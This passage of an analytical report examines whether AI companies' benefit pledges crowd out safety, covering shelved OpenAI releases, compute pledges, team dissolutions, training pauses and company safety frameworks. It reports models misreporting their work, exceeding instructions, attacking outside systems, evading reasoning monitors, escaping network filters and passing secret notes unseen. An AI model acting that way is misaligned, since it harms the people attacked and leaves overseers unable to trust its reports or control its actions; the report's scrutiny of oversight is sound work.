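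The good that GPT-6.1 Astra would have done for society is harder to judge. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes OpenAI calling Astra "state-of-the-art" in science and cybersecurity, among other things, but the line closely matches *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the earlier model. Customers still had that earlier model, so they lost only the improvement. OpenAI didn't mention scientists or hospitals when it explained the decision, though they may have come up in its discussions.

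OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1 even though competition and revenue both appeared to favor releasing it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the decision came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson doubts that it was a publicity stunt to make the technology look powerful, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk about model safety. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had insisted in August that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on without slowing down.

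OpenAI had some self-interested reasons to wait. Its models had already broken into other organisations' systems, and its leaders were due at the White House the next day. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, because the customer who gives it a task is often the first to suffer. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will give up a launch over this kind of failing. A model that served its customers perfectly and endangered only people who don't use it would be a harder test.

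The same day, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and used fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, whereas its predecessor did so 48 percent of the time without the usual safeguards. Despite the institute's findings, OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale while shelving its successor. Jackson concludes that OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be the one to make it.

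### What came out in November

OpenAI kept releasing models. Its *Safety* news page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same series, on October 26, and a product called GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The shelved model had been due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra.

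When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it called the model the best in the world for scientists and said it scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also cut prices by 20 percent and compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which suggests that it was at least as concerned with competition as with science. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts "a new standard for professional work" at the top of the page.

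GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on most tests of whether the model behaves as intended, according to the OpenAI system card reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

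OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it gave misleading accounts of its work, and leaving out obstacles is uncomfortably close to that. The new model may have been much better than the shelved one and still a little worse than GPT-6 Astra. Or OpenAI may have accepted behavior in November that it had rejected in September. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need the new and shelved models' scores on the same tests and the pass mark OpenAI applied each time.

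There is better evidence on the testing schedule. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested the model before release, gives its dates in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch. When it switched off the separate filters that screen for biological misuse, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every one. (With all the safeguards on, every version had refused throughout, so this gap would have mattered only if the filters had failed.)

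Outside testers had time to find a problem, and OpenAI fixed it before launch. That is better than testing for a week with a party already planned. But four days is a short time to act on a final report. If SecureBio had found something serious on November 13, OpenAI would have had to choose between keeping its launch date and doing another round of work.

### Grading the cases

Public evidence does not show that a benefit claim led a company to cut safety work in any of these cases. The strongest evidence is for competition, which people who knew about the decisions named as a reason in the GPT-4o launch and the shorter tests of 2025. In the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI put users' approval ahead of its testers' judgment, which is closer to a revenue motive. Benefit claims had their clearest effect in the defender programmes, where they helped to restrict access.

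ChatGPT Health's grade would be the most likely to change if OpenAI's internal records became public, because the company made its benefit claim early and the product then did badly in an outside test. In the table, "unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the point.

| Case | Benefit claim before or during the decision | Change in date or scope | Safety work cut or overruled | Other likely causes | Support for a trade-off |
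|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Only at launch, as far as is known | Early date; some features held back | Yes, according to staff; OpenAI denies it | Competition with Google | Weak |
| Shorter tests and late documents, 2025 | None known | Unknown | Less time for tests; documents late or missing | Competition | Weak |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No, only users' approval | Launched, then withdrawn | Yes, testers' doubts overruled | Growth and revenue | Weak |
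| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Yes | Later | No, more tests | Little direct revenue at stake | Counts against |
| ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Revenue, competition | Unproven |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Yes | Narrower access | None known | Publicity, large customers, limited computing power | Counts against |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, for cyber defence | Slower, with limits on use | No, more safeguards | Fear of another break-in | Counts against |
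| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, but only greater persistence | Release cancelled | No, safety staff prevailed | Reputation, product quality | Counts against |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Only at launch, as far as is known | Unknown | None known; one gap fixed | Competition on price and quality | Unproven |

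## What safety work has received in computing power, money, staff and time

A benefit programme can displace safety work only if it uses resources that safety teams need, and many of the programmes that AI companies describe use few such resources. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) opens with examples such as the World Health Organization's Africa office, which uses Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in less than an hour, down from up to a day. This takes some computing power, but the model already existed, so the work probably didn't require anyone to stop studying whether the next model might deceive its developers.

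Other projects compete more directly with safety work for staff. According to the same report, cyber defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and a company that supports such work needs its own security engineers.

To find out how much beneficial-use pledges compete with safety obligations, we would need figures on computing power, money, staff and time. Companies disclose a few of these figures. Reporters have obtained others from unnamed employees, and several are rough estimates.

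### The 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by that month, and the company had until 2027 to provide it. Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had.

Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and secured another 400 over the next four years. The 20 percent pledge would then be worth 20 units, or 4 percent of the total. Equal instalments would come to 5 units a year. But OpenAI never told the team whether to expect equal instalments or, say, 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth, according to a source quoted by Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The team lasted less than a year,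 and on the slower schedule OpenAI could have provided a single unit in the first year and still kept its pledge.

Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent. OpenAI budgeted its computing power every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

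These sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Still, they all agreed that the team had received far less than 20 percent, and Leike had complained publicly.

Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators in a letter that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still upholding the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this. It called Superalignment the company's main research bet but said that many teams would contribute. However, it also said that the computing power was for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. For example, stopping a chatbot from giving abusive answers is safety work, but it is hard to count as work on aligning superintelligence.

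Under OpenAI's interpretation, the company could have refused every request from Superalignment and still kept its promise, as long as it gives other safety projects enough chips by July 2027. Outsiders would need OpenAI's records to check whether it did.

Leike blamed "shiny products", but Kahn's report doesn't identify which projects got the chips that safety work was refused. They may have gone to ChatGPT, OpenAI's main source of revenue, or to training the next model in the race with rivals. OpenAI might say that both serve its mission, but neither is a programme for medicine or science. To blame a benefit pledge, we would need evidence that OpenAI refused a request from safety staff and gave the chips to a medical or scientific project instead.

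Some sources pointed to office politics. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, had voted to fire Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the team's access to chips got worse after that, because the team had lost the one person with enough standing to secure them. Another said the problem had existed from the start.

### Other figures on computing power

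Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development computing power between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI used about 12 percent.

Anthropic's six percent is a share of the computing power it used for research in one week, which may not be typical. Some safety work, such as arguing about what a strange test result means, also needs hardly any chips, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that a company founded out of concern for safety is neglecting it. Nor can the figure be compared with OpenAI's 20 percent, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had built up by a certain date.

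Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies should regularly report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they allocate computing power. If companies listed computing power for medicine, science and safety separately, the figures would show whether the share for medicine and science grows as safety's share shrinks, or the reverse.

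OpenAI now has automated systems watch its most capable models for signs of theft, sabotage or escape. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the watched models. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent in OpenAI's 2023 pledge. If the watched sessions use a tenth of a company's chips, monitoring them uses another 2 percent of its chips.

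Unlike most safety work, monitoring grows with the work it protects, including beneficial work. OpenAI requires it whenever Astra uses tools, so if a biologist at OpenAI ran Astra on a drug problem for a month, that would also require a month of monitoring. However, monitoring protects only against what the model does during those sessions, and OpenAI still has to find the extra chips to run it.

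### Grants and safety budgets

The OpenAI Foundation's benefit pledge is probably the largest in AI by stated sum. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to two causes, curing diseases and AI resilience. OpenAI gave one total for both, so we can't tell from it how much each will get. The foundation has since added a third programme, on civil society and philanthropy. Its home page describes all three but doesn't give an amount pledged or paid for any of them.

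Even a full breakdown wouldn't show what OpenAI spends on the safety of its own models. A company's safety budget pays people who can test a model before release, study how it behaves during training and tell the managers in charge to wait. A university team with a grant for AI resilience can't test a model without access to it. Adding the foundation's resilience grants to OpenAI's safety budget would therefore overstate the safety work done on OpenAI's own models.

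The same separation makes crowding out less likely. A grant to a malaria laboratory would compete with safety work only if the foundation paid in free use of OpenAI's models, or if OpenAI lent the laboratory its engineers. There is also a less direct route. Much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it can give away more if the company becomes more valuable, and this gives people who care about its medical work a reason to want OpenAI to grow fast. (The foundation's legal control over OpenAI is a separate matter from its grants.)

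Other companies have announced much smaller sums. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists put over $10 million into an AI Safety Fund for outside researchers. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $10 million every 80 minutes. Google's charitable arm announced $20 million in November 2024 for academics and nonprofits that use AI in science. All of these gifts are for outsiders, so we can't infer from them what Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta spend on their own safety teams.

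Experts estimated that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power to investigate one safety failure, the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI gave no figure, but wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays probably mattered more to the company than the cost of that computing power.

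### Dissolved teams

OpenAI has broken up several teams that worked on safety. In May 2024 it disbanded the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members, within days of both the team's leaders resigning. OpenAI reassigned the members within the company.

The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI as capable as people, ended that October. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving, that the team's economists would work under OpenAI's new chief economist, and that the rest would join other teams. In February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation.

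*OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company's restructuring, also says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on dangerous capabilities, right before the Hugging Face incident. The site's source for its list of four dissolved teams is a blog, so this claim is weaker than the others. OpenAI kept at least part of the team's work going, since in August 2026 it was still using its Preparedness Framework to judge whether Astra had reached a critical level of cyber capability.

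The four dissolved safety teams did different kinds of work, so their closures were not equal losses. Superalignment did technical research, while Mission Alignment mostly worked on communication. Dissolving a team also doesn't necessarily reduce the work. If 20 of Superalignment's 25 members had carried on with the same research in other groups, OpenAI would have lost the equivalent of five researchers. It would also have lost a dedicated team to argue for chips, though being a dedicated team had not helped Superalignment much in those arguments.

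None of the public explanations for these changes involves a benefit programme. The official explanations for the first three are resignations and reorganisation, and nobody has reported staff moving from any of these teams to work on medicine or science.

### Reassigned engineers

Anthropic has reported moving about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, starting in April 2026. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime, and each group of engineers had to meet security goals before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

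Anthropic later assigned dozens of technical staff to work indefinitely on alignment (making models behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. At the end of November it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The first to move came mainly from the teams that train models and run them for customers, and the rest are coming from the teams that build the models.

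These moves are the clearest evidence that safety work draws on the same people as other work. When security gained 150 engineers, customers had to wait for new features. In the two-task model, γ between safety and product work is therefore positive. The γ between safety and benefit programmes cannot be inferred from these moves, because no benefit programme is known to have given up staff.

The headcounts also overstate how much safety work was added. Reliability work keeps Claude running for paying customers, so not all of the 150 were doing safety work. A product engineer new to an alignment team needs time to become useful there. We don't know the size of the safety teams before and after, so we can't say whether Anthropic increased them by a tenth or doubled them.

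### Pauses at OpenAI

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring.

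When OpenAI announced the slowdown on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described this as a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI's account supports this description. Its research jobs had to move to new, more secure systems before they could restart, and it moved safety and alignment jobs first, which gave safety researchers priority access to chips for a few weeks. According to Forlini, work on customer products continued as usual, so the slowdown took time from building the next models.

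On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training to look up information got through a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, *Beijing Business Today* (2026) reported. OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its latest model and abandoned the run that had gone wrong. ChatGPT was unaffected. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient. But the monitoring worked quickly this time. Before the July break-in, OpenAI's agents had left one another secret notes for months without anyone noticing.

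### Pauses at Anthropic

Anthropic also paused some work in the summer of 2026, after its models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests. It suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It also suspended outside cyber evaluations of those models and, for a short time, its own. Those evaluations are safety work, so for a while Anthropic was learning less about how dangerous its models were. Suspending them was probably sensible, since the tests had become a danger to other people's computers, but it means we can't count every week of the pause as a gain for safety.

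On November 30, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) from November to January. The company wanted at least six weeks to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and Nolan reported that it might take longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it.

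How much a pause in training helps safety work depends on how the company uses the time. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but said that companies needed to spend the extra time on "serious preventative controls". A delayed training run also frees chips, but this helps safety researchers much less if the chips go to another training job instead of to them.

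### What moved the resources

| Change | Reason the company gave | Other pressure | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible critical cyber capability | Open letter from AI company staff | Frontier training |
| Anthropic's pause, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions by its models | The same letter | Riskier training and some cyber tests |
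| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | An agent's escape from its test environment | Earlier break-in | Training and testing of its latest model |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it | Protests, critics and former staff | Pretraining of its next model |

Incidents explain three of the four changes fairly well. OpenAI's announcement of its new safeguards listed the Hugging Face break-in first among the developments that had made the work urgent, although the company told reporters in August that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

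The other development was the finding about Astra. OpenAI had already committed in its safety framework to pausing a model's development once the model reached the critical threshold, so in this case a safety promise moved resources. The 20 percent pledge didn't, because there was no agreed way to calculate the figure, whereas the framework defined what would trigger a pause and testers could check whether it had happened.

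Outside pressure is harder to separate from the incidents, because the incidents produced much of it. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan reported that some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses. But the rogue agents had prompted the letter, and OpenAI stopped its riskiest jobs immediately after the break-in.

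Anthropic's November delay is the most interesting of the four because Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident prompted it. Critics had been pressing the company. Days before its shares began trading on November 19, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the 19th more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, so it may have decided on the delay before either event. The summer's incidents could also have changed its standards without being the immediate cause.

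The delay weakens the view that Anthropic would slow down only together with its rivals, which is how Mowshowitz had read its share prospectus a month earlier. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading can have many causes, but if investors do reward caution, a company can give safety more time without losing their support.

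No beneficial-use pledge is known to have caused any of these changes, and none prevented them. But the promise of benefits did influence how far the companies were willing to go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases, some of which had affected his family. He argues that stopping AI development would be undesirable, partly because "there are great benefits to AI" and partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Altman made a similar argument on the same day, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). He mentioned treatments for diseases and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

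Both men treat the benefits as a reason not to stop, which may limit how much time safety gets. Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a much more powerful model to develop the next one, yet Anthropic will start with 14 days. Perhaps Anthropic would wait longer if it expected its models to do less good. But competition alone could explain the shorter wait, because a company that waited 90 days when its rivals did not would lose ground to them.

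### What companies would have to publish

Nobody can tell from the existing figures whether benefit programmes take resources from safety, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much the benefit programmes use. The following would help:

- **Computing power by purpose.** Each quarter, companies would report the shares that went to safety, to products, to training new models and to each benefit programme, always measured against the same total. They would also list the larger requests they refused, along with the projects that got the chips instead. One such list from OpenAI for 2023 would settle what happened to Superalignment's share.
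- **Spending inside and outside the company.** A company's own safety budget needs to be separate from its grants and those of any related foundation. For grants, the amount paid each year matters more than the amount pledged.
- **Staff time.** Companies would give the hours spent on safety and on benefit programmes, and show where reassigned people came from and when they went back. Hours are better than headcounts because they also reveal what happens to the work after a team is dissolved.
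- **Dates.** For each major training run and release, companies would record the planned date, the actual date and the reason for any change, written down when they made it.

All of these figures would have to go back at least a year before a company made its pledge, and ideally cover similar companies that made none. Someone independent would also have to check them, since a company could easily relabel reliability work as safety or a sales project as medicine. Anthropic has said the outside evaluators it is bringing into the company will monitor measurements like its estimate of computing power. If they could also see what goes to medicine and science, Anthropic might be the first company for which outsiders could tell whether a beneficial-use pledge trades off against safety.

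## Which promise comes first under company rules and the law

Safety frameworks contain three kinds of rule for deciding between a promised benefit and a safety concern when they conflict, and most companies combine more than one kind.

A safety condition bars a company from releasing a model whose risk exceeds a set limit, however much good the model would do. A weighing rule lets the company accept more risk in return for more benefit. A rival comparison counts only marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to existing risk, for example from competitors' models.

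Let *R* be the risk if the model were the only one of its kind, *B* the benefit measured on the same scale, and *L* the limit. Let *E* be the risk before the release and *T* the total risk after it.

| Rule | Release the model if |
|---|---|
| Safety condition | *R* ≤ *L* |
| Weighing rule | *R* ≤ *B* |
| Rival comparison | *T* − *E* ≤ *L* |

Only the weighing rule contains *B*, so it is the only rule under which a bigger promise of cures can openly justify a riskier release. Under a safety condition, benefits can still influence the decision if nobody has defined the limit. An executive who has to decide whether a risk is "acceptable" may well find it more acceptable in a model that could treat cancer.

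When several companies judge their risk by comparison with rivals, each can stay within its limit while their combined risk grows well beyond it. If five companies may each add up to 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, they can all follow the rule and together add a full percentage point.

### The rules at five companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the clearest rule for weighing risks against benefits. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to say whether it believes the risks it has identified are "justified by corresponding benefits", and if so, why. This version took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

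OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability. But OpenAI may relax this requirement if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm that the rival had done so, announce the change, keep stronger safeguards than the rival, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

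Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) also sets a safety condition. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, an internal governance body must approve a "safety case", a written argument that the risk is under control, before Google releases the model widely. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

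Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (2025) promised to "pause development and deployment" if the company found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate. Its assessors also consider how much a model adds to the tools people already have. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) relies more on this comparison. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't make it safe. A model wouldn't meet the first condition if people could already carry out the same attack with other tools.

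| Company | Main rule | Allowance for other models | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighing | Yes, with extra approval | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Safety condition | Yes, on four conditions | Company leadership, subject to a committee of the foundation's board |
| Google DeepMind | Safety condition | Yes, in the February 2025 version | Internal governance body |
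| Microsoft | Safety condition | Yes, within the risk assessment | Senior executives |
| Meta | Rival comparison | Yes, in the definition of the danger | Senior executives |

Competitors matter in all five frameworks, but benefits have an explicit role in the release decision mainly at Anthropic. This fits the evidence from actual releases, where competition explained more than good causes did. The difference doesn't show that Anthropic is the least careful of the five, because it may just be the most open about a calculation that the others make without writing it down.

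### How Anthropic dropped its implied pause

Anthropic used to have a safety condition too. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

The policy set thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and put in place a set of safeguards called ASL-3. If those weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If these failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete weights it couldn't protect. It would also pause training equally capable models until its security was good enough.

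Anthropic had weighed benefits when it wrote the standards and did not weigh them again in these individual decisions. Under a footnote, customers' convenience counted only when several interim safeguards met the safety criteria, in which case Anthropic would choose the one that changed the customer's experience least.

However, another footnote allowed an exception to this condition. If a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the exception in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the policy.

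On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which no longer implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic gave several reasons for the change.

The main one was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

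Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, which made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act. Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguard levels so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose. Williams and Freund report that admitting a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it.

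Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, expected it to upset some people. He argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that readers could easily think it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

In explaining this change, Anthropic writes that careful developers who paused alone would lose their ability to do safety research "and advance the public benefit". The company thus gives future public benefit as one reason for weakening a safety promise, in the document that contains the promise. That is stronger evidence of a trade-off than anything known about a particular launch. Still, public benefit comes second in that sentence, after safety research, and the whole argument depends on what rivals do, so Anthropic would have had much the same case without mentioning benefits such as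 medicine.

#### What replaced the pause

Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons on its own. The old policy also required it, at higher thresholds, to protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers, but this is now only a recommendation for the industry.

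Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each Risk Report must describe the dangers, Anthropic's safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the company believes the benefits justify that risk. If its justification relies partly on a comparison with rivals, Anthropic must also describe the competition, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act.

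Williams and Freund, who wrote for the research organisation GovAI but gave their own views, at first disliked the change but came to accept most of it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They doubt that reporting a high risk will alarm the public, and perhaps legislators, as a pause would have. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. However, they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They particularly like that the reports cover models Anthropic uses only internally.

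I find their defence persuasive as far as honesty goes, but it leaves a gap.

A weighing rule works only if someone estimates the benefits as carefully as the risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Dario Amodei keeps opening his essays with AI's great potential, and that he asserts rather than argues that it will turn out well if everyone does their job.

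Amodei is also one of the two people who make the final decision on a Risk Report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Such a loss might lead anyone to give cures a lot of weight, but the essay calls for slower progress, so he evidently doesn't always put his hopes for medicine first.

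#### Amendments since February

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that appoints most of Anthropic's directors, ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 narrowed access to unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research.

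Some of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on that last threshold. If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses it, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

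In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. The two statements can both be true. But unless the trust asks for an outside review, one is required only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could therefore accept that the danger is arriving and still not owe anyone a review if the trust didn't ask for one.

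Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and said Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. So Anthropic paused even after dropping its promise to do so, though a voluntary pause also leaves it free to resume releases when it chooses.

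### What directors may weigh

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

The duty to balance is loose. Directors generally satisfy it if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't decide something that no person of sound judgment would approve. A court would probably accept a decision to delay a medical model for six months or to release it next week. The law thus protects directors who put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to. It also doesn't rank safety against beneficial uses, because both can count as part of the public benefit.

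Only shareholders can sue over how a company strikes this balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Patients waiting for a drug and people whom a pathogen might kill can't sue under this law.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary corporations. Their directors may spend money on safety, since a disaster would badly hurt the business, but they have no stated public benefit to balance against profit.

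### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI accepted a stricter rule when it restructured in October 2025. It signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office oversees charities in the state, and agreed to similar terms with Delaware's attorney general.

The company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints those directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order further safeguards or halt a release, even when a model meets the company's risk thresholds.

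This is the strongest formal protection for safety at any of the five companies, but it guards against the pursuit of profit and not the pursuit of beneficial uses, because the mission is to benefit all of humanity. A director who wanted to release a risky model to raise revenue would be breaking the rule, but he could claim to be following it if his reason was that the model would cure people. The committee's power to halt a release therefore protects safety better than the limit on what directors may consider.

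Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control illusory because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. When OpenAI restructured, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says the nonprofit remains in charge and now has far more money for its mission. The dispute would be easier to settle if the committee stopped a launch that executives wanted and OpenAI disclosed it.

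### When a safety statement turns out to be false

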